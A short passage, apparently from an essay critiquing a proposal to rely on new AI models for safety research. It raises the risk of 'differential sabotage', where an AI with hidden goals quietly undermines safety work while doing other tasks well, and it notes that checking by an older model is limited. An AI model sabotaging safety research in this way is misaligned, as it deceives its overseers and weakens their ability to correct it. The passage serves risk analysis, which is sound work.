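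The proposal also relies on a model when people know least about it. One of the most serious concerns in *AI for AI safety* is "differential sabotage", in which an AI with hidden goals does other work properly but undermines safety research. A company could have an older, better understood model check the new one's work, but this would take up part of the month, and the older model might not recognise some errors.
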